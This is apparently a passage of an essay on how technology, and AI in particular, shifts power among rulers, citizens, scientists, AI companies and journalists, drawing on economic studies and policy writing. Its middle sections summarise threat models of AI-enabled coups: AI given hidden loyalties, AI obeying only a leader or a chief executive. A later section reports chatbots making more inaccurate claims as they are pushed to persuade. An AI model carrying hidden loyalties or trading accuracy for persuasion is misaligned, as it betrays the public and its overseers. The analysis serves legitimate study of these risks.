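People's ability to refuse together depends partly on whether they can communicate. *Liberation Technology*, published by Microeconomic Insights, summarises a study by the economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei of how the spread of early mobile phones affected protest across Africa between 1998 and 2012. They compared small areas within the same country. When economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in an area with full mobile coverage than in one with none, depending on how they counted protests. Coverage had no effect on protest in good economic times.

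Phone companies may build first in towns, where protests are also more common, so coverage and protest could rise together without one causing the other. To address this, Manacorda and Tesei used differences in lightning, which damages equipment and so delays coverage for reasons that have little to do with politics. Lightning had no relationship with protest before mobile phones arrived, which supports their reading.

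They attribute about half of the effect to better information and half to better coordination. The effect was stronger in countries that were not democracies and where the state had captured the traditional media. Phones therefore seem to have helped most where people had a grievance and few other ways to learn how many others shared it.

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) studied the next generation of networks, which let people browse the web and watch video on a phone. They matched surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with maps of 3G coverage. In an average region, 39 per cent of the population gained access during the decade, and confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51 per cent.

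Guriev and colleagues think people were learning about corruption. Corruption scandals raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark, 3G raised confidence. Confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves, did not change.

Guriev and colleagues also examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, where the average expansion of 3G reduced the incumbent party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Populist parties on the right and left gained votes, but the rest of the opposition did not. Unlike a 2.5-point fall in a survey, losing votes can remove a government, so these losses made incumbents easier to remove. Power did not necessarily become less concentrated, though, because an election can give the same powers to someone else.

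The two studies partly support each other, although Guriev and colleagues found that the older phones were, if anything, associated with higher approval of governments. They explain the difference by noting that a committed minority can organise a protest while most people remain content. Both studies rely on lightning to separate cause from coincidence, so both would be wrong if lightning affected politics in some other way. According to Microeconomic Insights, Manacorda, Tesei and Tabellini later found that mobile internet increased support for extreme right-wing parties in Europe, which fits part of what Guriev and colleagues found about populists.

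3G reduced confidence in governments only where they did not censor the internet, even though more people went online under censorship too. So a network helps people act against a ruler only while the ruler does not control what people can read and share on it.

### Cameras that help the police prevent protest

The Chinese government has bought digital technology for its own use on a very large scale. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 protests and other episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of government purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police and other security agencies there bought 0.20 standard deviations more of this AI in the following quarter.

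Beraja and colleagues used weather to test whether the purchases worked. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, some weather conditions made a local protest more likely than others did. The researchers checked whether the same weather produced less unrest in places that already had more AI. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would have been misleading, because the police were buying it where they expected trouble.

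It did. Leaving out the other terms in their equation, and measuring everything in standard deviations, the result was

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × AI.

Where the amount of AI was average, weather one standard deviation more favourable than normal raised unrest by 0.92. Where AI was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought.

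The estimate of a quarter has a wide margin of error, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to a half. Beraja and colleagues counted unrest from news reports, so a place where officials suppressed the news could look calmer than it was. To address this, they checked their counts against sources such as Radio Free Asia and compared more and less politically sensitive kinds of unrest. They found similar patterns. They do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

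They found that a year after buying AI, local police forces hired fewer people, and more of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. The government needed fewer street officers in its coalition but more officers who could work with the software's output.

The purchases also helped the companies that sold the technology. Within two years of their first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 per cent more software than before, including commercial products. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. If politically motivated spending improves the technology, and better technology makes the regime more secure, the regime has the means and a reason to keep buying.

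Phones can therefore make it easier for citizens to find out that others are angry too, while facial recognition can make it easier for the police in the same city to identify those who protest. A ruler who controls both the network and the cameras has much less to fear from either. These studies do not measure which effect is larger overall, and the periods they cover end before today's generative AI became widespread.

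### Could AI remove the need for a coalition?

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that if AI became better than human experts at the work needed to seize power, one person or a very small group could take over a country, even an established democracy, without many human supporters.

They think this could happen in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people deploy unaware of those loyalties. Or a few officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion and weapons development until they had enough power to stage a coup. After a coup, a strike would have little effect if AI could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could replace even the coup's supporters.

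In the earlier example, the last ten supporters cost the ruler only 10 a year. Replacing them adds little to the ruler's income, but it removes the only people who could still overthrow the ruler. A ruler who fears a coup might pay much more than 10 to be rid of them. Automation could therefore be worth more to an insecure ruler than the money it saves.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their power without anyone planning a coup. Governments compete with one another, and those that rely on human labour may fall behind because it is slower and more expensive than AI. AI also appeals to leaders because officials can build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle, while AI systems do neither if the government succeeds in controlling them. As AI takes over more of the work, the state needs citizens less as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People could still vote,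 but governments would have less and less reason to care what they wanted.

An AI-enabled coup puts a person or a small group in charge, whereas gradual disempowerment could leave effective control with AI systems and with institutions that no human really directs. That outcome would not meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, which requires some actor to acquire the power, but most people might lose just as much power.

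Kulveit and colleagues compare the AI-dependent state to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from something like oil rather than taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without asking much of anyone else. The irrigation study by Bentzen and colleagues, which included oil production only as an adjustment, provides some independent support for the comparison. Countries that produced more oil per person were less democratic. This relationship was clear in a sample of 154 countries but too imprecise to rely on in a sample of 137.

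Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it became an oil producer and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive a fall in the state's financial dependence on its citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts, police and army. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce that need along with the need for taxpayers, a combination that no oil state has experienced.

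### Would machines replace the people who can refuse?

These arguments assume that machines would replace the people whose refusal now restrains a ruler. Some evidence from Chinese police forces suggests that the replacement is partial. Facial recognition reduced the need for patrol officers but increased the relative need for desk staff, who might also refuse to cooperate. However, the software these forces bought could only identify people. AI that could analyse the results and decide how to act on them might replace the desk staff too.

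Partial automation can leave the remaining workers with a great deal of power. If an army automated everything except loading its weapons, the loaders alone could stop it, and each of them would matter more than a single soldier did before. But a ruler can watch, bribe or threaten ten loaders much more easily than ten thousand soldiers. The workers' power therefore depends on whether any group that remains essential can still refuse and survive the consequences.

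We can also overestimate how often people refuse now. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems in use in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including number-plate readers and facial-recognition vans. It finds that human oversight can fail because the people operating a system do not follow the rules meant to restrain it. Replacing an official who already approves whatever the computer recommends would remove very little protection. The comparison covers only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, so it cannot show how common such officials are across government.

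Still, counting refusals would underestimate their importance. A ruler who expects soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd may never give the order, in which case the soldiers' power restrains the ruler but no refusal is recorded. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its security forces, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Robots would not give a government this reason for restraint, because they have no families among the people it might harm.

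Machines do not have to obey one person, though. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against misuse and to check their systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. An automated army that reliably refused illegal orders could be harder to use in a coup than a human one, since nobody could bribe or frighten it. But the people who choose what the machines obey may be the same people who would benefit from having machines that obey them.

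The people a ruler wants to replace also have some influence while the ruler still needs them. Generals can see that an army answering directly to the president would leave them with no power, and they have the weapons to resist it. Davidson and colleagues reply that military competition could lead governments to adopt such systems hastily and without adequate safeguards. That seems plausible for a country that expects to lose a war, but less so for one at peace, where the generals could delay adoption. Hidden loyalties are more worrying because people cannot resist a change they do not know about.

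The end of American conscription suggests that citizens can lose one form of leverage without becoming powerless. The United States stopped drafting young men in 1973 and remained a democracy. Its government still needed their work and taxes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century. If AI made that share collapse and also replaced soldiers and officials, the state would lose most of its remaining reasons to bargain with the public. It would still have to bargain with the AI's owners, unless it owned the AI itself.

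## Scientists, engineers and the companies that employ them

Believers in technocracy, or rule by experts, expect the people who understand a technology to gain power over rulers who come to depend on it, because nobody else can judge the decisions that matter. Others argue that experts work for whoever pays them, so their knowledge adds to their employer's power rather than their own.

Russell gives an ancient example of experts whose knowledge did bring them power. Babylonian priests could predict eclipses, and they kept the method secret to strengthen their hold over the people. Such power lasts only while the knowledge stays scarce. Greek thinkers learned what the Babylonians knew and soon worked out why eclipses happen.

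### Rule by scientists and rule by means of science

Russell used "scientific oligarchy" mainly to mean a party that monopolises power and uses science to keep it, as in Soviet Russia, Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany, rather than a government of scientists. He expected mass psychology, the study of how to persuade crowds, to become the most important science in politics, although its experts so far had been advertisers, politicians and dictators, not professors. He imagined researchers under a future dictatorship finding out how to convince schoolchildren that snow is black, and how much it would cost per head. In this satire the researchers do the experiments, but the governing class keeps the results secret and gains obedient citizens.

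Russell thought that British civil servants dictated most policy because ministers could not cope with them, not because the officials were experts. He complained that all the Ministry of Agriculture knew about mangel-wurzels was how to spell them. If he was right, officials owed their power to their place in an organisation, and expertise alone did not give anyone that power.

Russell thought scientists keep some indirect leverage, because a ruler who mistreats them gets worse science. He thought Germany might have won the war if Hitler had tolerated Jewish physicists, and that Russia would have less grain because Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. He predicted that within fifteen years Soviet military technology would be markedly inferior to the West's. That prediction looked poor by 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. A dictatorship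 could apparently leave the physicists it needed alone while it persecuted biologists.

Lewis imagined a group with far more power, the Conditioners. They would reshape human nature through selective breeding, conditioning before birth, and education and propaganda based on a perfected psychology. He foresaw a few hundred of them ruling billions. Later generations would be weaker than the Conditioners, even if they inherited wonderful machines, because the Conditioners would already have decided how those generations would use the machines.

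Lewis worried most about how the Conditioners would make their choices. Earlier teachers passed on moral norms that they also had to follow. He argued that because the Conditioners would decide what everyone else regards as good, no idea of good could guide them, and they would act on whatever impulses they happened to have. This conclusion seems hasty, because Lewis himself allows that a reformer can criticise one moral rule by appealing to a more basic one. Conditioners could do the same if they kept some of their values fixed. His conclusion holds only for people who treat every value as open to redesign at once.

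Lewis's Conditioners, whoever they are, have an "omnicompetent state" as well as scientific technique, and they need both. He points out that Plato and John Locke also had detailed plans for bringing up children, but these achieved very little because real mothers, nurses and children were obstinate. A psychologist with a perfect theory but no schools to apply it in would achieve no more than Locke did.

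In his farewell address of January 1961, famous for the phrase "military-industrial complex", President Dwight Eisenhower also warned that federal money might dominate the nation's scholars and that public policy could become captive to a "scientific-technological elite". In the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*, he discusses the cost of research and says that teams in laboratories had overshadowed the lone inventor and that a government contract had become "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity".

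The two fears are compatible. A few advisers with access to the president might steer policy while thousands of other scientists depended on federal grants. The elite would then be the people who held the right posts, and most scientists would not share its power.

### The physicists and the hydrogen bomb

The American atomic physicists had a better chance than most experts to rule through knowledge. They had built a weapon that destroyed two cities, much of what they knew was secret, and no politician could check their calculations.

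On 29 and 30 October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee met to advise the US Atomic Energy Commission, mainly on whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, led the committee. Everyone present opposed developing the bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* quotes the majority's view that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". In a minority report, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

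The committee also had practical arguments. Nobody yet knew whether a hydrogen bomb would work, and Milestone Documents adds that the project would take resources away from atomic bombs, which could already deter the Soviet Union. The committee thought American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation even if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb.

The members reaffirmed their advice in December, but President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The physicist Herbert York later judged, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the committee had been basically correct.

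One reason is that the question was only partly about physics. The atomic energy commissioners wrote that they could not finally resolve it themselves, in a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Physicists could estimate the size of the explosion, but whether the weapon would make Americans safer depended on what the Soviet Union would do, and generals and diplomats also claimed expertise on that.

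The physicists also disagreed with one another. Edward Teller, who wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, had told Fermi in 1945 that if it was possible, they could delay it by some years but not prevent it. Truman needed only enough willing physicists to do the work, so stopping him would have required nearly everyone with the skill to refuse. Suppose ten teams can build a weapon and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Scientists are therefore much better placed to make a weapon possible than to stop others from making it. Making a weapon possible is a real power, since no politician would have asked for a hydrogen bomb if physicists had not thought of it first.

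Oppenheimer's later career shows how much an adviser's influence depends on the people he advises. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance after a hearing that re-examined his 1949 advice. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, his questioner read out a line from an annex he had signed, which said that "a super bomb should never be produced". Oppenheimer said the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent, but conceded that the annex opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

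The committee's members were not mere servants either, because they told the government something it did not want to hear, though the decision was not theirs to make. But the case is a hard test for technocracy, since presidents pay close attention to weapons of this size. Advisers probably prevail more often on matters that politicians leave alone, which is roughly what Russell observed about civil servants.

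### Who controls AI

In AI, the people most likely to gain power are the researchers who design the models, the heads of the companies that employ them, and the owners of the equipment the models need.

Researchers at a leading company can have a lot of leverage. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within a week. The employees could defeat the board because the company was worth little without them. But they used this power to restore their boss, and their threat was credible partly because Microsoft had the computers they would need.

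Researchers outside the big AI companies have much less leverage. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that research groups without industrial-scale computing can study small models, or uses of large ones, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about the most advanced systems. Free cloud computing from companies helps universities, but it may steer their research towards topics that suit the provider, as Eisenhower expected federal money to do.

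The best figures on the equipment come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The study uses the Herfindahl index to measure concentration in the layers of the AI supply chain. Many sources group small holders together, and Akimitsu left that group's squared share out of the sum, so the calculated scores are minimum estimates. The last column of the table gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce each score.

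| Layer | Largest holders | Index | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | One company, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies, 63% together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Three companies, 74% together | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One company, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
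| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

For the AI chips themselves, Akimitsu reports only that one company supplies about 86 per cent. That share alone would give an index of about 7,400. Electricity has no score because the obstacle is a wait of about five years to connect a new power station to the American grid, rather than a dominant seller.

Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused mostly on the least concentrated layer, the companies that make models. The table's comparison is not quite like for like, because it counts companies in some layers and countries in others. The developers of leading models score only about 500 when counted by company, but when counted by country they scored 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in the first part of 2026, which is higher than the score for memory. The figure for model use also comes from a single service,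 OpenRouter, whose customers can use many companies' models and probably shop around more than most people do.

A near-monopoly over a cheap input matters mainly because the holder can cut off the supply. Suppose gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip. If its price tripled and the manufacturer kept using the same amount, the chip would cost only 0.2 per cent more, but a manufacturer with no gallium could not make the chip. China banned exports of gallium to the United States in 2024.

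Suppliers like these can withhold something essential, but they have little control over how others use it. ASML could refuse to sell a machine, but it could not make a chatbot recommend a political party. The head of an AI company could try to, as long as the company's own suppliers kept supplying it. Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for cases where a company's terms of service or technical choices settle important matters that the people affected cannot easily negotiate. He adds that models that seem to compete may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

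### How long a lead lasts

A company's head has less power over customers who can go elsewhere. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

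The gap depends on what one measures. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, but Alexander Barry, also of Epoch AI, found a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

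Even a ten-month monopoly would be short. A company that refuses someone its best model today probably can't keep the same capability from them for much more than a year. This holds only while other developers keep publishing weights and governments let them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. People who download a model also need chips to run it, so open weights may shift some power from model companies to chip owners instead of spreading it widely.

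### Could a company overpower a government?

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI starts to speed up AI research, because the same gap in time would mean a much larger gap in capability. The top companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years.

The arithmetic is simple if capability grows by repeated doubling. When it doubles every d months, a developer that is L months ahead leads by a factor of

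2^(L/d).

Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of the tasks they can complete, and that closed models double that length every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to one month and the gap stayed at 4.4 months, they could complete tasks about 21 times as long.

Cotra thinks a company with a lead like that could threaten a state in two ways. Police and armies will increasingly need AI to defend people against other AI, and they might find that only one company's AI was good enough. If that AI obeyed the company's chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

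Her argument depends on how fast the feedback is, as she acknowledges, and on rivals failing to catch up by hiring the leader's staff or stealing its model. Weapons need factories as well as designs, and a company that wanted more chips would still need TSMC and its suppliers, though it could keep using the chips it had.

Governments have the means to stop this, but they have to see it coming and act in time. In a comment on Cotra's essay, Linch argued that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch controlling the release of models and the values that developers train into them. Governments can cut off a data centre's electricity or arrest a chief executive, and the American government kept firm control of the hydrogen bomb. But a company that keeps its best models private hides the evidence of its lead, and a calculation like Raschka's, which uses only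 public models, would miss it. A government might also struggle to arrest the chief executive if its army already depended on the company's AI.

Nationalisation would not disperse the power either. It would give a head of government control of the AI, which he or she might use for a coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe.

Cotra would instead require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party verifying both. The first rule would make a hidden lead much harder to keep, but it would also make the most capable AI available to criminals. She is less hopeful about keeping several companies equally advanced, because a close race leaves them less time to make AI safe.

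### When AI does the research

The same change would weaken the scientists. Truman needed willing physicists to get a hydrogen bomb, but a company whose AI did research as well as people would need far fewer human researchers, so a threat to resign like the one at OpenAI would have little effect.

The check on dictators that Russell described would also weaken. Hitler could not persecute Jewish physicists and also keep them at work for Germany, but a dictator with AI scientists could persecute human ones with much less harm to the state. Russell's other reason for optimism, that dictatorships come to treat new ideas as heresy, would still apply. If a government trained its AI to accept Lysenko's biology, the AI's methods would probably produce no more grain than Lysenko's did.

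AI could also help a scientist who works outside the large companies. She might use an open-weight model to do work that used to take a whole laboratory, if she could afford the computing. Politicians could use AI to question their advisers, which would undermine the technocrats' claim that nobody else can judge the decisions. But a minister who cannot check the AI's answers would depend on the company that trained the AI instead of on an adviser.

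"Scientists" is therefore a poor name for the group that gains power. In 1949 the decision belonged to a president, and in AI most of the power belongs to company heads, the owners of scarce equipment and the governments that can overrule them. Researchers at the leading companies are a partial exception for as long as their employers cannot replace them. A physicist who founds an AI company may become very powerful, but that power depends mostly on her control of the company and not on her knowledge of physics.

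## Journalists and the control of public information

Most people learn about public events from someone else, so whoever reports those events can influence what a whole country believes. How many people have this influence depends largely on how many separate outlets can survive. Russell observed in 1924 that modern printing and advertising made one newspaper with a large circulation far cheaper to produce than many with small ones. He concluded that where the press controls opinion, people hold the same opinions and, in particular, read the same news.

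Suppose that reporting, editing and typesetting an issue cost 1,000, and that each copy costs another 1 to print and deliver. With a circulation of n, the cost per copy is

1 + 1,000/n.

A copy costs 11 to produce at a circulation of 100 and 1.10 at a circulation of 10,000. Ten newspapers that sell 1,000 copies each spend 20,000 in total, while a single newspaper could sell all 10,000 copies for 11,000. The single newspaper can use the 9,000 difference to cut its price or hire better reporters, and either will tend to draw readers away from the small papers.

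The tendency has limits, because readers want news of their own town, and readers in the same town may want different politics. In *Do Newspapers Serve the State?*, Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues (2014) count 470 American cities that still had at least two daily newspapers in 1928, including 25 with five or more.

Outside money can also keep a small newspaper in business. If readers pay 2 per copy, the newspaper in the example needs 1,000 of them to cover its costs. If advertisers pay another 1 per copy, it needs only 500. A newspaper with 100 readers and no advertising loses 900 an issue, but a political party or a rich person might cover that loss in return for favorable coverage.

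### The journalist, the owner and the government

Journalists, owners and governments share the power of the press. Journalists decide what to investigate and how to describe it, owners can dismiss them, and governments can license, pay or threaten both. In 1872 the *Free Press*, the official Democratic newspaper in Detroit, risked that status by refusing to support the party's presidential candidate, Horace Greeley. According to *Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova, 2009), its editor could keep his editorial line only by raising capital and buying out an owner who was in conflict with him.

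Petrova also reviews studies of how much an outlet can influence voters. The arrival of Fox News in some American counties before the 2000 election made people there more likely to vote Republican. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the then-independent television channel NTV increased the vote for the opposition party it supported and reduced the vote for the pro-government party. These studies measure the influence of a channel as a whole, so they can't show whether its owners or its journalists had the power. Distinguishing between the two requires a case in which control changed hands but the medium stayed the same.

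### German radio under two governments

Russell expected broadcasting to become powerful propaganda once people were satisfied that it was not propaganda. German radio fitted this pattern for a while. From 1926 a regulation kept political content off the air. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, began to broadcast political news that favoured itself and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. He had never had access to the radio before, but he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

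*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares election results in districts with stronger and weaker radio signals, estimated from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters. In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2 per cent of the vote, and the paper estimates that they would have won 22.3 per cent without radio. In March 1933 they won 43.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 41.0 per cent without radio. By these estimates, radio hurt the Nazis while their opponents controlled it and helped them once they took control of it.

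The stations had placed their transmitters to reach the most listeners, so places with good reception differed from others in ways that might also affect voting. Adena and colleagues adjusted for population, distance from large cities, earlier election results and other factors. They also found that signal strength had no effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. A hidden difference between the districts would probably have shown up in that election too, so this result is reassuring.

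Radio was only one of the Nazis' advantages in 1933. They also arrested Communist leaders and violently attacked Social Democratic meetings. Adena and colleagues attribute 2.9 percentage points of the party's vote share to radio, about a quarter of its gain since the previous November.

The Nazi broadcasts also seem to have been less persuasive than the earlier ones. Assuming four voters per radio subscription, Adena and colleagues calculate that radio persuaded about 37 per cent of its audience not to vote for extremist parties in 1930, but only about 10 per cent to vote for the Nazis in 1933. This was partly because the Nazis aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

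Even after the Nazis had established a dictatorship, controlling the radio did not let them control what listeners thought. In cities with a long history of anti-Semitism, which Adena and colleagues identified partly by massacres of Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, anti-Semitic broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. In places with a sizable Jewish community and no such history, the broadcasts had the opposite effect.

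In the second half of 1932 the Weimar government centralised the regional broadcasting companies and put them under the Ministry of the Interior, so Hitler inherited a network the state already controlled. After the March 1933 election the Nazis replaced any station employees they thought unreliable. The journalists and producers had worked in the most powerful new medium of their time, but whoever ran the government controlled it.

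### Newspapers, parties and advertisers

American newspapers in the late nineteenth century belonged to private owners, but most were officially affiliated with the Republican or Democratic party. Parties rewarded these newspapers with government printing contracts. Brooklyn, for instance, allowed up to $100,000 (about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars, according to Petrova) for four official partisan newspapers to publish its new laws. In return, the parties expected their newspapers to support every official decision and leave out conflicting views. Independent newspapers could be just as biased, but their editors could print what they wanted.

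Petrova tested whether advertising helped newspapers become independent, using records of 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885. Where advertising was one standard deviation more profitable, a newspaper was between 2.2 and 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent, depending on the method. Rising advertising rates could account for about a third of the growth in independent newspapers over those years.

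Independence might have caused the higher advertising rates, if independent newspapers could charge advertisers more. Petrova therefore also used rates in neighbouring cities and, for Massachusetts, local restrictions on posters and handbills, which changed the value of newspaper advertising for both partisan and independent newspapers. The Massachusetts estimates point in the same direction as the others, but at 44 to 73 percentage points they are too large to take literally. Petrova thinks the difference in size probably comes from measurement error in the other estimates.

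Politics also had an influence. County seats, the towns where county governments sat, had fewer independent newspapers despite higher advertising rates, presumably because politicians there had more contracts to hand out. New newspapers were also more likely to be partisan if they started in a presidential election year. The published version of Petrova's *Newspapers and Parties* (2011) likewise concludes that both politics and advertising mattered.

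A newspaper that stops depending on a party may come to depend on its advertisers. The historian Gerald Baldasty, whom Gentzkow and colleagues quote, thought that by 1900 advertisers had replaced parties as the main backers of the press. This is probably an improvement for a newspaper with hundreds of small advertisers, since it can offend any one of them without losing much revenue, but a newspaper that depends on advertising from one department store is not much freer than a party newspaper.

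Gentzkow and colleagues asked whether politicians in office could use contracts and jobs to tilt the press in their favour. They tracked how American daily newspapers changed when a new party took control of a state government between 1869 and 1928. To separate the government's influence from changes in what voters wanted to read, they adjusted for presidential voting and also studied very close elections.

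Democratic newspapers did not gain readers after Democrats took over a state, although they should have if patronage had worked. The estimated effect on their share of circulation was slightly negative, and Gentzkow and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about two percentage points.

The exception was the South during and after Reconstruction, which followed the American Civil War. Republican state governments there were trying to win over a hostile population, and the ruined economy left newspapers with few readers and advertisers. When Democrats regained control of these states, the Democratic share of daily circulation rose by about 10 percentage points. Governments therefore seem to have had the most influence over newspapers that could not support themselves, which fits Petrova's finding about advertising.

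The newspapers in Petrova's study could be partisan without being under government control. Parties controlled many newspapers, but each party had its own, and the party out of office could keep its newspapers going until the next election. This protects against government control only where at least two parties can survive defeat, so we can infer little about Germany after March 1933 from the American results.

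The evidence for the null result is also limited. Gentzkow and colleagues measured content by counting how often newspapers mentioned each party's candidates, and they had these counts for only 7 per cent of their data. The counts would not reveal that a governor had quietly persuaded an editor to drop one damaging story.

### How journalists lost control of distribution

A newspaper that owned its presses and delivery vans could decide what its readers saw first. Online, search engines and social media platforms make much of that decision. An editor can still put an investigation at the top of the newspaper's site, but many readers arrive through a link to a different story and never see it.

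The internet has reduced the cost of publishing for almost everyone. If the fixed cost in the earlier example fell from 1,000 to 10 and extra copies cost nothing, a writer with 100 readers would spend 0.10 on each of them. This should disperse power, and it does let many people who could not have afforded a printing press publish their work. But a six-month investigation of a corrupt minister costs about as much as before. And because nobody can read everything others publish, the companies whose software selects and ranks it gain some of the influence editors used to have.

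AI chatbots go further, because they can give readers an answer instead of a list of articles. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7 to 10 per cent worldwide. Among active users, 44 per cent trust AI-generated news, but only 4 per cent regularly click through to the original sources.

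The change appears to be at an early stage, since nine in ten people don't use chatbots for news in a given week. If it continues, a newspaper could supply the facts in a chatbot's answer without gaining a reader or any advertising revenue. Petrova's results suggest that this would also matter politically, because a newspaper that loses its advertisers has more reason to look for a patron.

Journalists keep some leverage over AI companies because a chatbot cannot report what happened at a council meeting unless someone finds out. In Emerson's terms, AI companies depend on journalists as a group, but hardly at all on any one newspaper if three others covered the same meeting. A newspaper with an exclusive story has more leverage, but only until its rivals repeat it.

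Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier media because a printing press only amplified people's speech, whereas some AI systems shape information and hold power of their own. They are right that a press never chose which facts to leave out. But the company that trains a chatbot can change which facts the chatbot leaves out, for every user at once. No newspaper owner has had that much control over reporters, who can argue, resign or take the story elsewhere. For now, power therefore seems to be moving from journalists to AI companies rather than to the AI itself.

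### How persuasive chatbots are

Besides selecting the news, another way to influence readers is to argue with them directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of such arguments in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. After a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the only model they followed up.

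In these experiments, telling the model to use facts and evidence increased its persuasiveness much more than giving it information about the participant. Models with that instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Information about the participant, which many people fear AI will use to tailor its arguments, added less than half a point.

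About 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the share usually fell as the models became more persuasive. When the researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling one model to make things up did not have that effect. Perhaps the models ran short of true claims when they had to produce so many.

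Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 written conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters could choose the issues, spend about eight paid hours on research and compete for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Change in opinion, in percentage points |
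|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
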